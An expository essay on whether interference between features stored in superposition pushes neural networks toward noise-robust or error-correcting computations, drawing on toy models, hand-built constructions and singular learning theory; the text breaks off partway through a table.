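# Do neural networks learn noise-robust computations because their features interfere?

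## Superposition, interference and what "noise-robust" means

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations. In a layer of 1,000 units, or neurons, the activations for each input are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and later layers compute from that point.

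Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the algorithms that trained networks run. This would be easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but that seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is superposition. On this view, the network represents more properties of its inputs than it has dimensions, so each property that is present slightly distorts the values read off for others. Every later computation then runs on slightly wrong values, so training plausibly pushes networks towards computations that tolerate small errors. But this hypothesis combines different kinds of claims, and some may be true while others are false.

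### Features, directions and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, model each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activations are the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ.

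A later neuron can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. This account of features is not self-evident. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature and only tentatively prefer one, and nobody has a list of the true features of any language model.

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, however, so a network can represent many more features if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Language models do seem to have many features to represent. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic language model, and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

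The price of overlap is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, split a reading into signal and cross-talk. For directions of length 1, the reading of feature i is

xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ,

and the sum on the right is the interference: what the other active features add to a reading that should depend on feature i alone. It has one term for each other feature that is present. If all of a million features were present at once, it would swamp the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, the condition that only a few of the many features are active on any one input. Language plausibly meets it, since most words in most texts do not refer to Martin Luther King.

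### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built about the smallest network in which this trade-off appears. Their synthetic inputs have m features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the m values into d numbers, with d smaller than m, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and the biases b to make x′ match x as closely as possible, penalizing errors on more important features more heavily. The columns of W are the feature directions, so we can see what the network has learned by inspecting W.

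With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity. When the features are usually present, the two most important ones get perpendicular directions and the network drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features form two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the top two features however sparse the data are. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a later analysis of the same model, explains that a linear readout decodes the features too poorly to make superposition worthwhile, and that the ReLU changes this by filtering out negative interference.

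In the simplest case, an input has a single active feature, i, at strength 1. Every other feature j should read zero but receives wⱼ·wᵢ, and so contributes ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)² to the loss. The ReLU sets negative overlaps to zero, and a slightly negative bias does the same for small positive ones. In the pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so a bias of −0.31 removes all four false readings, but it also cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Making the directions about a fifth longer, with a bias to match, restores the true reading at full strength, but the filter still removes weak signals along with the noise. A feature present at 0.5 reads 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads zero.

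Inputs with several active features are harder. Shi and colleagues analyze the extreme case of two on–off features stored in one dimension, as +1 and −1. A ReLU readout is exact when only one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel, and the readout is zero for both. If each is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and ignores the other, so sharing the dimension gives lower error whenever p is below one half. A linear readout never explains more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

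This toy model only stores and retrieves features. A useful network also has to compute new features from old ones. Computation in superposition means computing more of these new features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

### How large is the noise?

Overlaps are large in two dimensions, but in a wide layer they are small and numerous. Take 10,000 features with random unit vectors as directions in d = 1,000 dimensions. The overlap of two such vectors is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.032. Suppose k = 20 features are active at strength 1. The reading of an absent feature is then a sum of 20 overlaps with random signs, with a typical size of √(k/d), or about 0.14. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for random Gaussian directions and a stored vector of fixed length, these readings follow a normal distribution with this spread.

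Suppose a neuron counts a feature as present when the feature's reading exceeds 0.5. That threshold lies 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable exceeds it about once in 4,900 draws, so about 2 of the 9,980 absent features will be counted as present on each input. Missed features are much rarer, at about 0.003 per input, because only 20 features are present.

| Dimensions | Active features | Typical noise | False positives among 10,000 features |
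|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.20 | 62 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.20 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.28 | 380 |
| 250 | 20 | 0.28 | 380 |

The noise depends only on the ratio k/d, and the number of errors rises very steeply with that ratio because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution. Halving the width raises the number of false positives from 2 to 62, three times the number of features actually present. With the threshold raised to 0.6, the network with 1,000 dimensions makes about 0.1 false positives per input and misses about 0.04 features. But real features vary in strength, and a higher threshold misses the weak ones, as in the pentagon.

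Training can barely reduce the average overlap between features below that of random directions. A lower bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that 10,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.030, against 0.032 for random ones. But training can change which features overlap, for instance by giving the larger overlaps to features that seldom occur together. Some evidence suggests that real interference has structure of this general sort. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) derived interventions from interference patterns that two small language models share, and found that the interventions shifted the behaviour of much larger models in predictable ways. Treating interference as independent random noise therefore gives a first estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

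One correction is clearly upward, because the count k has to include every feature active in the layer, even those the neurons in question don't read. Li and colleagues show that if a computation reads only a quarter of the active features, it needs four times the width.

### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust to noise" can mean that the output stays about the same despite small changes to the input, such as static on a photograph. A network may do this by removing the static in its first layer, in which case we learn little about the later layers from its robustness.

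"Noise-robust" can also mean that the output stays nearly the same when activations partway through the network change slightly. Interference is an error of this kind, so the hypothesis is directly about robustness to activation noise. Experimenters test this by adding a vector to a layer's activations and measuring the effect on later layers and the output.

A network is robust to weight changes if its output changes little when its parameters change and the input stays fixed. This kind of robustness matters in singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that bears on which solutions training favours. It is related to, but distinct from, robustness to activation noise, since changing one layer's weights changes the activations that the next layer receives. A network that tolerates changes to weights it never uses may still be sensitive to noise in the activations it does use.

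All three are usually statements about random or typical disturbances. Robustness to worst-case perturbations is far more demanding. In the numerical example, the activation vector has a length of about 4.5. Adding a vector of length 0.5 along the direction of an absent feature lifts that feature's reading to the threshold, while a random vector would need a length of about 16 to move the reading as far. An adversary who controls the input instead of the activations can choose which 20 features are active. Choosing those that overlap most with some absent feature can push its reading to about 2, twice that of a feature that is present. Li and colleagues warn against treating reliability on random inputs as robustness. For the logical operations they study, protection against every choice of k active features among m requires a width of order k² log m, while protection against random choices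 requires order k log m. Elhage and colleagues suggested early on that superposition may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, deliberate changes that fool a network.

### Tolerance and correction

A network shows error tolerance when adding noise to a layer barely changes its output, but this can happen for different reasons. Perhaps no later layer reads the directions in which the noise lies, so the noise passes through without affecting the output. Perhaps the last step picks the largest of several scores, and the noise is too small to change which score is largest. The third possibility, and the only one that counts as error correction, is that some layer shrinks the noise, so that a later layer holds a cleaner signal than an earlier one.

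For a single on–off feature with reading r, two ReLUs are enough to correct errors:

f(r) = ReLU(2r − 0.5) − ReLU(2r − 1.5).

Readings below 0.25 become 0, readings above 0.75 become 1, and those in between move away from 0.5. In the example with noise of 0.14, this resets about 96% of the absent features to exactly zero. But this correction takes two neurons per feature, so 10,000 features would need 20,000 neurons, far more than a layer in superposition has. The correction therefore has to run in superposition too. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs error-correction layers that do this for certain sparse logical circuits.

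A useful correction must also preserve the signal, so later layers should still respond when a feature's reading rises because the feature is present. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore argues that a network that corrects interference should react less to changes along generic directions, which mix a little of many features, than to changes along the features themselves. This feature-specific error correction is a sharper prediction than tolerance, because a network equally insensitive to small changes in every direction would be tolerant but would not show this difference.

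### Four claims

The question of whether networks learn noise-robust computations *because* their features interfere comes apart into four claims.

1. **Interference is large enough to matter.** With 5 active features in 1,000 dimensions instead of 20, the simple threshold would produce a false positive about once in a hundred million inputs, and there would be little for training to respond to. Nobody can measure the ratio k/d directly in a language model while its true features are unknown. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the evidence for superposition itself as indirect, and resting chiefly on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sparse combinations of directions, many of them interpretable. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, come at it from another side. In a version of the toy model they found that loss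 rises in proportion to the number of active features, and in the output matrices of four families of language models they found mean squared overlaps of roughly 1/d, as crowded vectors should have. That makes interference at the output quite credible. They treated individual tokens as the features, however, and the result says little about the middle layers, where most of the computation happens.

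2. **Computing despite interference requires tolerance or correction.** This is a mathematical claim, and depth is the main argument for it. If each of twelve layers added independent noise of 0.14 and none removed any, the spread would reach 0.49, and some 1,500 of the 10,000 features would pass the threshold falsely. Much depends on the standard of success, though. Hänni and colleagues ask for readings within a fixed error on *every* input, whereas the toy model minimises an average. The two can diverge wildly. In one case that Li and colleagues simulated, a layer computing a vast number of logical operations made at least one mistake on 85% of inputs, while the expected share of wrong operations was below 10⁻²¹. A network that trains on average loss might simply live with some kinds of error.

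3. **Training finds such solutions.** A construction proves that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may settle on something else, such as representing fewer features or computing in a way that the theorists did not foresee. Small networks with known features allow a direct check. In language models the check has to go through perturbations, and there a flat response shows tolerance, with correction still to be established.

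4. **Interference is the reason it finds them.** Even a network that demonstrably corrects errors might have learned to do so for some other reason, for example because training favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights. Testing this claim takes a comparison: vary the interference, hold as much else as possible fixed, and see whether the robustness follows. If networks with ample room for all their features turned out just as robust as crowded ones, this claim would be in serious trouble, whatever became of the other three.

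## Mathematical constructions: what computing in superposition requires

Whether a network that computes despite interference must tolerate the resulting errors or correct them is a mathematical question. Networks with hand-chosen weights are well suited to studying it, because their designers know every feature and can calculate every error. Hänni and colleagues designed such a network to perform logical operations on features that are either present or absent, with many more features than neurons. Later authors cite this network when they write that superposition requires error correction.

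### Readings with a margin

Hänni and colleagues first define what it means for a layer to hold a feature in usable form. Let a(x) be the layer's activations on input x, and let fₖ(x) be 1 if feature k is present and 0 if it is absent. The layer represents the features ε-linearly if each feature has a read-off vector rₖ such that

|rₖ·a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

for every input. Absent features then read within ε of zero, and present ones within ε of one.

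A more common standard is linear separability, which requires only that some threshold separate readings with the feature from readings without it. This is too weak for further computation. Suppose the activations are points in a square centred on zero, where the first feature is present when the first coordinate is positive and the second feature is present when the second coordinate is positive. A threshold at zero reads each feature perfectly. But points with a feature lie arbitrarily close to points without it, and a ReLU layer can't turn an arbitrarily small difference in its input into a fixed difference in its output. Hänni and colleagues show that no ReLU layer of any width makes "both features are present" linearly separable. If there is a margin between the two sets of readings, two neurons are enough. The margin also makes correction possible, since a reading of 0.1 can only come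 from an absent feature.

### All pairs at once

The central task in these constructions is to compute the logical AND of every pair of m features. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 10,000 features, that takes about 50 million neurons. Far fewer neurons are enough if only a small number of features, at most s, are active at once.

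Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. If n features in its subset are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(n − 1), which is 0 when n is 0 or 1, and 1 when n is 2. A later layer reads "A and B" by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

If each of 100,000 neurons has a subset of features that includes each feature with probability 0.02, any two features share about 40 neurons. Suppose five features are active. If A and B are both among them, all 40 neurons they share output at least 1, and the average output is about 1.06. If A is active but B is not, a shared neuron outputs zero unless its subset also includes one of the other four active features, and the average is about 0.08. If neither is active, the average is about 0.004. The 100,000 neurons therefore give usable readings of 50 million ANDs.

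Averaging matters because the individual neurons are unreliable. When only A is active, about 8% of the neurons that A and B share are wrong by a full unit, so a network that read just one of them would sometimes make a large error. The average over 40 is nearly always slightly off, typically by 0.04 to 0.12, but a threshold can remove an error that small. In a wider layer, the subsets can include each feature with a lower probability while each pair still shares enough neurons, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons.

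For a fixed error, the width therefore needs to grow only as a power of log m. However, this result holds in the limit of very large m. The proof includes each feature with probability log²m/√d. With 10,000 features, natural logarithms and a probability of 0.01, this requires 72 million neurons, more than one for each pair of features. Better-chosen constants help, as in the example above, but we can infer little from the theorem about networks of ordinary size.

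So far, each feature has had its own input. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must first read the features from overlapping directions, and its width has to grow as a power of m. The paper gives the exponent as 2/3 in its abstract and 1/2 in its theorem. Both are far below the exponent of 2 required when each pair has its own neuron.

Even a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias represents all the ANDs, if it is wide enough. To read "A and B", one adds the activations of the neurons to which A and B contribute with the same sign and subtracts those of the others. A feature can therefore be readable even if no later layer uses it. The layer has no mechanism for removing errors, which stay small only because the readout averages over many neurons. A single layer can therefore compute in superposition without error correction or even training. Trained networks may well use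 other solutions, and Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found one with dense connections for this task.

### Why errors grow with depth

Errors can grow exponentially when the output of one such layer becomes the input of the next. Suppose two present features each have the value 1 + e instead of 1. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) then outputs 1 + 2e, so the error has doubled. If this happens at every layer, an error of 0.03 grows to 0.48 after four layers. An absent feature may then have the value 0.48 and a present one 0.52. Errors with independent random signs also grow exponentially, but by a factor of √2 per layer, so they take eight layers to reach 0.48.

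A clamp made of two ReLUs, which resets readings below 0.25 to 0 and those above 0.75 to 1, stops this growth if applied early enough. After three layers of doubling, the error is 0.24 and the clamp removes it. After four, the error is 0.48 and the clamp only reduces it to 0.46.

But the clamp needs two neurons per feature, and a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron therefore has to help remove noise from many features at once, but it receives only one weighted sum of them. If the sum is 0.3, the neuron's output is the same whether one feature is wrong by 0.3 or thirty features are each wrong by 0.01.

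A linear layer can't remove the interference. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readout of 10,000 features from 1,000 dimensions leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. Nonlinear units do much better when there are enough of them. Li and colleagues give the AND of each pair of features its own threshold unit, which outputs exactly 0 or 1. With 10,000 features, 20 of them active, their leading-order formula implies that a vector of about 2,700 dimensions is enough to get all 50 million ANDs right with high probability. The vector is small, but the layer that reads it needs 50 million units. The hard part is removing the interference with few neurons as well as few dimensions.

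### Correction in superposition

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues does this with a random code. Each feature gets a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each neuron. The layer reads every feature with the old read-off vectors, then adds the reading, multiplied by the assigned sign, to each of that feature's neurons. If the readings were perfect and no two active features shared a neuron, each neuron would receive exactly −1, 0 or 1.

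When readings are imperfect, each neuron also receives the errors of all the features assigned to it, and most of those features are absent. Because the signs are random, these errors largely cancel. A staircase function built from eight ReLUs then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest integer between −2 and 2. If the summed error is below one third, the rounding removes it completely. Averaging the rounded values of a feature's neurons, with their signs, gives the feature's new reading.

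The new readings still contain some error, because the random sets overlap and active features sometimes collide in the same neuron. This error is of order √(s/d), up to logarithmic factors, and it depends on the new code, not on the incoming errors, so the layer performs error correction in the strict sense. Hänni and colleagues show in a lemma that if m is at most about d^1.5 and the incoming interference ε is small enough, one layer can return the same features with interference ε/c, where c is a large factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

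The condition on the incoming interference is where the limit on capacity comes from. Each neuron serves about m/√(sd) features. If each reading has an error of about √(s/d), the summed error is about

s^(1/4) · m^(1/2) / d^(3/4),

which becomes small only when d grows faster than m^(2/3). Take 10,000 features, 20 active features and 1,000 dimensions. Each neuron serves about 70 features, each with a typical error of 0.14, so the summed error is about 1.2. The rounding tolerates only a third, so this correction layer would fail badly. Even with 10,000 dimensions, as many as there are features, about one neuron in nine would round to the wrong integer.

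For deep computations, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct. Their main theorem concerns logical circuits with m features per layer and L layers, where L may be any polynomial in m and at most s features are active at each stage. A network of depth 2L and width

d = Õ(m^(2/3)s²)

can emulate such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The tilde hides powers of log m. Half of the network's layers do nothing but correct errors, and without them the proof has no way to stop the exponential growth. The factor s² is also expensive. Leaving out the hidden factors, the network is narrower than the circuit only if m exceeds s⁶, which is about 16,000 features for s = 5 and 64 million for s = 20.

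### How much computation fits

Width m^(2/3) is not the smallest possible. Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound on network size and give a construction that comes close to it. Their proof counts parameter settings. If one architecture must be able to carry out any of a large set of tasks by changing only its parameters, it needs at least one parameter setting per task. Even a task as simple as reordering 10,000 features has 10,000! versions, and specifying one takes about 118,000 bits. At eight bits per parameter, that requires about 15,000 parameters, or a square weight matrix with about 120 neurons on each side.

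In general, computing m′ outputs of this kind requires at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, it also requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The same holds for ANDs of chosen pairs of features. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. The bound applies to any activation function and any pattern of connections, and a version of it still holds if the network is allowed to make errors on some inputs.

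The matching construction uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers, and it makes no errors. It sorts the inputs by how many outputs each one affects and handles each class differently. An input that affects few outputs goes to channels, which are small, overlapping groups of neurons that belong to particular outputs. (Later work found similar channels in small trained networks.) *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the near-quadratic capacity to thresholding, which Adler and Shavit apply after each stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues carry approximate values forward and clean them periodically. Thresholding makes the values exact again, so errors don't accumulate across stages.

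Adler and Shavit assume a constant number of active features, and their extension to s active features multiplies the required network size by a factor of order s·2^s·log m. For s = 20, s·2^s alone is about 21 million. So both constructions are efficient only when there are very many features and very few of them are active. The lower bound is far more general, but it is a bound on information and would also hold for a network without interference, so it doesn't show whether a network has to correct errors.

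### Packing whole circuits into one network

Logical gates are convenient because their outputs are discrete. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea to arbitrary small networks. Its construction packs many of them into one large network with fewer neurons than they have in total, provided only a few are in use on any input. The number of small networks that fit grows roughly with the number of parameters in the large one, in line with Adler and Shavit's bound.

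The large network has a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Each small network stores its values in a random subspace of this vector. To run a small network's layer, the large network reads that network's values back out and applies its weights. The subspaces overlap, so the other active networks add an error to the input of every neuron. Bushnaq and Mendel call this read-in interference. There is a second error because several small networks share each large neuron, which may therefore fire for the wrong one. They limit this error through redundancy, using many large neurons to represent each small neuron and averaging over them so that the few that misfire have little effect.

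The construction relies on noise tolerance to handle the first of these errors. Bushnaq and Mendel require that the small networks tolerate some amount of random noise in the inputs to all their neurons without noticeable changes in later activations. They then make the large network wide enough to keep the read-in interference below that amount at every layer, and the small networks have to tolerate the interference that remains. Because the construction assumes tolerance, its success isn't evidence that superposition produces tolerance. If anything, it shows which circuits are suitable for packing.

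The original calculation also contained a mistake. A commenter found that the noise matched the published estimate for one layer but grew too much from layer to layer, and Apollo Research later added a notice that some of the mathematics was wrong. A corrected version appeared in June 2025. It assumes tolerance only for inactive circuits, meaning that if small errors reach one, its next layer must still output exactly zero.

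This weaker assumption is enough because most circuits are inactive on any input. Suppose T circuits, each d neurons wide, share a layer of D neurons. If every neuron passed errors on, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than one whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. If inactive circuits absorb small errors, neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay at zero, so noise can travel only through the few neurons that serve active ones. The mean squared error then grows linearly with depth, by order T(d/D)² per layer for each active circuit. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, D²/d² circuits fit. Nothing corrects the errors in active circuits, so those errors accumulate.

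*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the corrected version in a network with hand-written weights, which had 557 circuits of four neurons each in layers of 1,000 neurons. Each circuit had to rotate a point in the plane by a fixed angle at every layer. Plain rotations turned out to violate the tolerance assumption, because rotating an error doesn't change its length. Each circuit therefore also got an on–off switch that keeps its output at zero when the circuit is inactive. A one-ReLU switch doubled its own errors at every layer, so the two-ReLU clamp replaced it, which meant that half of each circuit's neurons were used for error correction.

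With one active circuit, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for four of the five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. The errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. Once the error on a switch exceeds a quarter, it passes through the clamp and turns on neurons that should be silent. These neurons add more errors, which turn on more neurons. This runaway process is called a "seizure" in the paper.

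According to one of them, the method works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For this network, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. In theory, superposition allows many more circuits than that, but it gave no gain at this size. Larger networks should have more room.

### Does every network have to correct?

Hänni and colleagues prove that a network with correction layers can emulate deep circuits, but they leave open whether a network without those layers could do the same. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite them for the stronger claim that a network computing in superposition "must implement error correction".

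A more general argument for why noise robustness is necessary applies to any architecture in which every layer adds interference, later layers depend on earlier results, and the chain is long. Suppose each layer multiplies the incoming error by a factor g and adds fresh interference of 0.03. With g = 2, the error reaches 0.45 after four layers. With g = 1, it can still reach 0.36 after twelve. The error stays bounded at any depth only if g is below 1, and with g = 0.5 it never exceeds 0.06. But a layer can't shrink all differences this way, or the signal would vanish too. Its response therefore has to be flat around 0 and 1 and steep between them, as in a clamp.

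A network could avoid the need for correction by being wide enough. Interference shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the width, so if errors double at every layer, each additional layer requires halving the initial error, which takes four times the width. Ten additional layers require about a million times the width. This may be acceptable for short chains, but for long ones correction requires far less width. I think this efficiency is the strongest reason to expect deep networks to correct errors, though it doesn't make correction necessary.

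Many circuits in real models may also be too shallow to need it. An error of 0.03 that doubles at each layer is only 0.24 after three layers, so a single threshold at the end can recover the answer.

Another approach is to prevent interference. Gibson (2025), in *Block Structured Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that runs any one of D²/d² circuits with no error. It divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks and identifies each circuit by a pair of blocks, i and j. The input starts in block i. A label for block j then adds a huge negative bias to every other block, so that only block j can have nonzero activations at the next layer. The weights from block i to block j compute the circuit's first step. The next layer's weights from j back to i compute the second step, and the computation continues to alternate between the two blocks.

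With 1,024 neurons in blocks of eight, there are 128 blocks and 16,384 circuits, and the labels take only 135 more neurons. The ReLUs suppress unwanted signals here, but they don't need to correct any values, because the active block receives only its intended input. A network can therefore have more circuits than neurons without error correction.

The design allows only one active circuit at a time. If a second circuit, from block k to block l, runs at the same time, block j receives an unwanted signal from k at full strength, because the weights from k to j, which belong to a third circuit, are still present. Gibson acknowledges that the design doesn't directly generalise to several active circuits. It also receives the identity of the active circuit in a clean code at the start, whereas a language model has to determine from noisy activations which computations are relevant. The example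 refutes the universal claim but provides little evidence about networks that handle twenty features at once.

The width a network needs also depends on how accurately its features must be read out, and by what method. ε-linear representation requires a linear readout to be accurate on every permitted input, and Shi and colleagues review a proof that this takes a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width only roughly proportional to that number. This search is a more complex computation than one ReLU layer performs, but the difference in width shows that some of the difficulty comes from the choice of readout. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that later evidence may call for a different definition.

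Most of the constructions also depend on features being Boolean. A clamp can turn 0.9 into 1 because 0.9 is not a permitted value. If a feature represents how positive a review is, 0.9 may be the correct reading, and later layers cannot distinguish it from a 1 with an error of −0.1. A network can still reset small readings to zero, but this also removes weak signals. The rotation circuits behave this way, removing small errors while inactive but passing on errors in the rotated point unchanged when active. For continuous features, we should therefore expect correction mainly near zero, and a network that removes errors from absent features may not correct them in present ones.

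Finally, real models may contain fewer independent computations than the hypothesis assumes. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that a model can use one set of neurons for every look-up that returns "Paris", whether the question is about the Eiffel Tower or the capital of France. In very early results from one co-author, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, rarely seems to have more independent pieces of circuitry than neurons in a layer. If that holds up, such models store many features in superposition but do much less computation in superposition, and the pressure to correct errors is weaker than the constructions imply.

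### Interference is not random failure

Engineers have long known how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, though their results may not carry over to superposition. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that repeating each operation and taking a majority vote can make a circuit of faulty logic gates reliable, even if the gates that compute the majority are faulty too. This works as long as each gate's failure rate is below a fixed threshold.

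Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022). In their model, connections fail at random and every neuron's output carries Gaussian noise. To correct for failing connections, they replace each ReLU with a bundle of ReLUs and take medians instead of votes. In simulations, this works up to a failure rate of about 3.7%. Gaussian noise is harder to correct, because averaging N copies of a neuron reduces it only by a factor of √N. They therefore encode values in a pattern of phases, modelled on the grid cells that mammals use to track their position.

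Zlokapa and colleagues distinguish error correction, in which perfect components repair a damaged signal, from fault tolerance, in which the components making the repair are also faulty. Superposition is a problem of error correction, because the neurons of an ordinary artificial network compute their functions almost exactly and the errors are in their inputs.

Once training is over, the input and the weights completely determine these errors, so the same input produces the same interference every time. Three copies of a neuron with the same weights would make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not correct it. Redundancy helps only if the copies share their neurons with different features, which is why the constructions assign neurons at random or limit the overlaps. The corrected circuit-packing scheme also reshuffles the assignments at every layer, because two circuits that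 kept sharing neurons would keep adding to each other's errors.

Because interference errors are predictable, unlike random faults, training can also arrange the overlaps so that features that often occur together interfere less. A trained network may therefore need less correction than a random code with the same number of features, by an amount that depends on the data.

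## Singular learning theory: why training might favour robust solutions anyway

Interference gives a deep network one reason to tolerate or correct errors, but there may be another that doesn't depend on superposition. Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data about equally well, but they differ in how much the weights can change before the fit gets worse. Solutions that tolerate larger changes take up more of the space of possible weights, so training may be more likely to end in one. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this idea mathematically precise for Bayesian learning.

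### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it on n training examples. The result is another distribution, the posterior, and not a single trained network. Each region of weight space holds a share of the posterior proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

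F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example at the region's best point and λ is its learning coefficient. The terms left out grow no faster than log log n. A region with low free energy is probable, so both a high loss and a high λ count against a solution. The loss term grows much faster with n, so λ matters most between solutions that fit equally well. If two such solutions have values of λ that differ by 1, the odds between them are n to 1. With a million examples, that is a million to one in favour of the lower λ.

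The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's loss by less than δ. For small δ, this volume is proportional to δ^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving δ therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying weights that meet the stricter standard takes about λ more bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the link to description length precise by proving that λ appears in the excess length of a certain code for compressing data with a neural network.

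In simple statistical models, λ is just half the number of parameters. If the loss is w², it stays below δ as long as |w| is below √δ, so V(δ) is proportional to δ^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. With d parameters of this kind, λ is d/2. Neural networks break the rule in several ways:

- A weight that never affects the output adds nothing to λ.
- If the loss is (uv)², λ is 1/2 although there are two parameters, because u can take any value while v is zero.
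- If the loss is w⁴, it stays below δ for |w| up to δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

Two networks with the same number of weights and the same outputs can therefore have different values of λ, depending on how they compute those outputs.

λ has been calculated exactly for some solutions of the toy model of superposition. Chen, Lau and colleagues studied a version with six features in two dimensions and one active feature per input in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). It has 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights and six biases. When the six feature directions form a hexagon, λ is 8.5, which is half of 17 rather than half of 18 because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the loss. A pentagon drops one feature, which leaves two weights and a bias free to vary, so λ falls to 7, but the loss rises from 0.048 to 0.069. The pentagon should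 therefore dominate the posterior when there are few examples, and the hexagon when there are many. By the free energy formula, the switch should come at about 600 examples, and in samples from the posterior it came between 600 and 700.

Storing a sixth feature in superposition raised λ by 3/2. The six-feature solution was less tolerant of weight changes than the five-feature one, so superposition doesn't automatically bring this kind of robustness. But the toy model only stores features, and the argument for error correction is about computation.

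### Misread symbols and majority votes

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that error correction can lower a program's λ. They study Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a table of rules. A universal machine reads such a table from a tape and carries it out. In their model, this machine can misread each symbol of the table with a small probability, independently on each reading. These probabilities are the parameters. A correct program is the point where they are all zero, and its λ depends on how quickly wrong outputs become more likely as the probabilities rise.

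If a program reads one crucial binary symbol once and misreads it with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability ε. Because the model also includes a small error rate in the recorded outputs, the loss is about ε², so λ is 1/2.

Now let the program read the symbol three times and take a majority vote. The output is wrong only if at least two of the three readings are wrong, which has probability

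3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For small ε, the vote's loss is about 9ε⁴, and λ is 1/4. To keep the loss below 10⁻⁴, ε must stay below 0.01 for the single read and 0.058 for the vote, about six times as much. To keep it below 10⁻⁸, the limits are 0.0001 and 0.0058, a factor of 58. Both programs give the same outputs when there are no errors, but the vote has far more neighbours with low loss.

In general, if a program tolerates up to s misreadings of a symbol, it takes s + 1 misreadings to produce a wrong output, so the loss is of order ε^(2s+2) and the symbol contributes at most 1/(2(s + 1)) to λ. Murfet gave an earlier, simpler version of the argument in 2024, with a weaker bound of 1/(s + 2).

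| Misreadings tolerated | Reads in the vote | Probability of a wrong output | Contribution to λ | Bound from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | about 3ε² | 1/4 | 1/3 |
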